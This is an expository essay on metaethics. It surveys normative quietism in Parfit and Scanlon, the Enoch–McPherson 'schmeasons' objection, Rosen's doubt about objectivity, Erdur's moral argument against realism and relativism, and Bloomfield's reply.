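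According to Parfit, some moral claims are true in the fullest sense, but nothing in the world has to make them true. Wodak (2016), in *Why realists must reject normative quietism*, names him, along with Dworkin, Nagel and Scanlon, as one of quietism's most notable supporters. We can establish by calculating that there is a prime number between 8 and 12, without also finding out whether the number 11 exists in some region beyond space and time. Parfit thinks that in the same way, it can simply be true that we have a reason to prevent agony. Enoch, by contrast, thinks a realist has to add moral facts to the contents of the universe and defend the addition.

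In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon divides what we think about into domains, each with its own standards. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he holds that physicists settle whether there are bosons by scientific reasoning, and mathematicians settle whether there are sets of a certain kind by mathematical reasoning. Likewise, if a driver will hit a pedestrian unless she turns the wheel, she has a reason to turn it, and we can know this by thinking carefully about reasons. Scanlon thinks it is confused to ask what else in the world makes it a reason, because that applies the standards of one domain to another.

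A domain can still fail by conflicting with science, as belief in witches does, because witches are supposed to have effects in the physical world. According to the review, a domain can also fail if its judgements never settle into a coherent pattern, as happened when William James and Henry Sidgwick tried to put communication with the dead on a scientific basis. Scanlon thinks that claims about reasons don't conflict with science, though he doubts that every question about reasons has an answer.

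McPherson objects that Scanlon's view only moves the problem. If poking Artemis with a stick would make her suffer, that is a reason not to poke her rather than a reason to poke her, and a realist should be able to explain why. Scanlon appeals to the standards of good reasoning about what to do, but someone could adopt the opposite standards and reason from them just as carefully. McPherson asks what makes Scanlon's standards correct.

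### The problem of counter-reasons

In *What do you mean "This isn't the question"?*, Enoch and McPherson (2016) press this objection with two examples. One is about magical elves that live in a part of the universe with no causal connection to ours. A careful storyteller could set consistent standards for talking about them, and nothing she said would conflict with science. If a domain's own standards settle what exists in it, the elves seem to exist.

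In the other example, a community guides its life by "schmeasons", or counter-reasons. Its members criticise each other, give advice and deliberate much as we do, but reach very different conclusions. Their fundamental standards might imply that another person's pain counts in favour of causing it. We call it bad that they respond to counter-reasons instead of reasons, and they call it "schbad" that we respond to reasons. Each community does well by its own standards, and domains give us no way to say that theirs are worse except by using ours.

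Scanlon calls the problem illusory. Claims about counter-reasons conflict with claims about reasons only if we take them to be claims about reasons, just as a rule of draughts conflicts with a rule of chess only if somebody mistakes it for a chess rule. If the other community means something else, it can be right about counter-reasons while we are right about reasons. Scanlon says the important question about elves and other odd entities is whether we have any reason to be concerned with them.

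Enoch and McPherson reply that they never claimed the two communities contradict each other. They object that the other community is thinking about the world in the wrong terms, and that Scanlon cannot say so from any neutral position. They compare him to a character in one novel who says that its events are privileged over those in another. They also ask what it means to decide whether to take up a domain by asking if it is worth our concern. If a domain's worth determined what is true in it, 2 + 2 might not have been 4 had arithmetic been useless. Wodak raises the related objection that if quietism were true, people could create reasons from nothing.

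Enoch and McPherson think a heavier realism does better, because it implies that only one of the two communities tracks the normative structure of reality. This at least identifies something the other community is missing. But that community may claim to track a counter-normative structure, and Clarke-Doane's example of "ought" and "ought-twin" suggests that knowing about both structures would not settle which to follow. Scanlon can reply that which to follow is a question about reasons, which he has already answered. This reply is consistent, but it will not satisfy anyone who hoped realism would give us an advantage over the other community that did not depend on our own standards.

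### Rosen's doubt about objectivity

In "Objectivity and Modern Idealism" (1994), Gideon Rosen doubts that Crispin Wright's criteria for realism, or any others, separate facts that are fully part of reality from facts that are less so.

Jokes illustrate his reasoning. Suppose that a joke is funny if it tends to amuse people like us. Whether it does is an ordinary fact about human psychology. An anthropologist who never laughed at our jokes could discover it, just as she could discover that a certain plant makes us sneeze. If this fact is fully objective, and the joke's being funny consists in it, it is hard to see why being funny should be any less objective than being twelve words long, even though it depends on our reactions.

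The same reasoning applies to response-dependent theories of morality. If wrongness were whatever a certain kind of person would condemn, facts about wrongness would be facts about what such people would condemn. They would depend on people's responses but be no less factual than other facts.

Rosen's doubt leaves some of the dispute untouched. Error theorists deny that there are any moral facts, and expressivists deny that the function of moral judgements is to describe such facts, so neither view depends on ranking facts by how real they are. We can also still ask whether cruelty would be wrong if a gas made everyone enjoy it, and the answer depends on whether wrongness varies with our reactions. Dunaway, in *Realism and Objectivity*, points out that "realism" and "objectivity" are technical terms with no exact equivalents in ordinary English, yet most philosophers will agree that morality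 is not objective if an act is wrong for a person just when she disapproves of it. Their agreement on such cases suggests that the words mark some real difference, though perhaps a less profound one than the history of the debate implies.

### Erdur's moral case against both sides

Melis Erdur argues in *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong* that to ask whether morality is objective is to ask an ordinary moral question, whether we should stand firm in our strongest convictions. Realists point out that slavery was wrong even when most people accepted it, and conclude that we should judge it wrong everywhere. Relativists point to people who enslaved others while sure they were objectively right, and conclude that we should treat our convictions as only what we think. Erdur says that both sides reason from what strikes them as wrong, and that neither has metaphysical evidence.

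Erdur thinks that the relativist's position is unstable, because someone who genuinely cares about racism cannot also regard their opposition to it as just their opinion. Her objection to realism, in "A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism" (2016), is that it is a moral mistake to base our obligations on an independent moral reality. For example, a man who would accept slavery if he learned that the independent moral facts allowed it seems to be paying attention to the wrong thing, since he should be moved by what happens to the slaves.

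A realist can agree that slavery is wrong because of the slaves' suffering. When she adds that its wrongness does not depend on opinion, she is not giving another reason to oppose it. Dworkin similarly observes that nobody tries to prove abortion wrong by insisting that its wrongness is objective. Erdur's description also fits popular arguments for realism and relativism better than it fits those of Harman and Street, who start from how we explain our beliefs and how those beliefs evolved.

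Bloomfield thinks the metaethical question matters even if no answer to it would settle whether abortion is wrong. He compares it to a dispute in the philosophy of science over whether theories should be true or need only fit what we observe. That dispute will not tell physicists how quarks behave, but it matters when two theories contradict each other, because someone who asks only for fit can use both, while someone who wants the truth cannot accept both.

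He suggests that metaethics similarly affects how much authority morality has over us, what counts as evidence for a moral claim, how we should teach children and how we should handle disagreement. If moral knowledge comes from experience rather than from reason alone, for example, studies of how people's lives go will carry more weight in moral arguments. Parents who are error theorists have to decide how to teach their children to behave well, knowing the children may later conclude that morality, like Santa Claus, isn't real.

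Some of these effects may be smaller than Bloomfield suggests. For example, a quasi-realist can teach her children, as a realist would, that cruelty is wrong no matter what anyone thinks.
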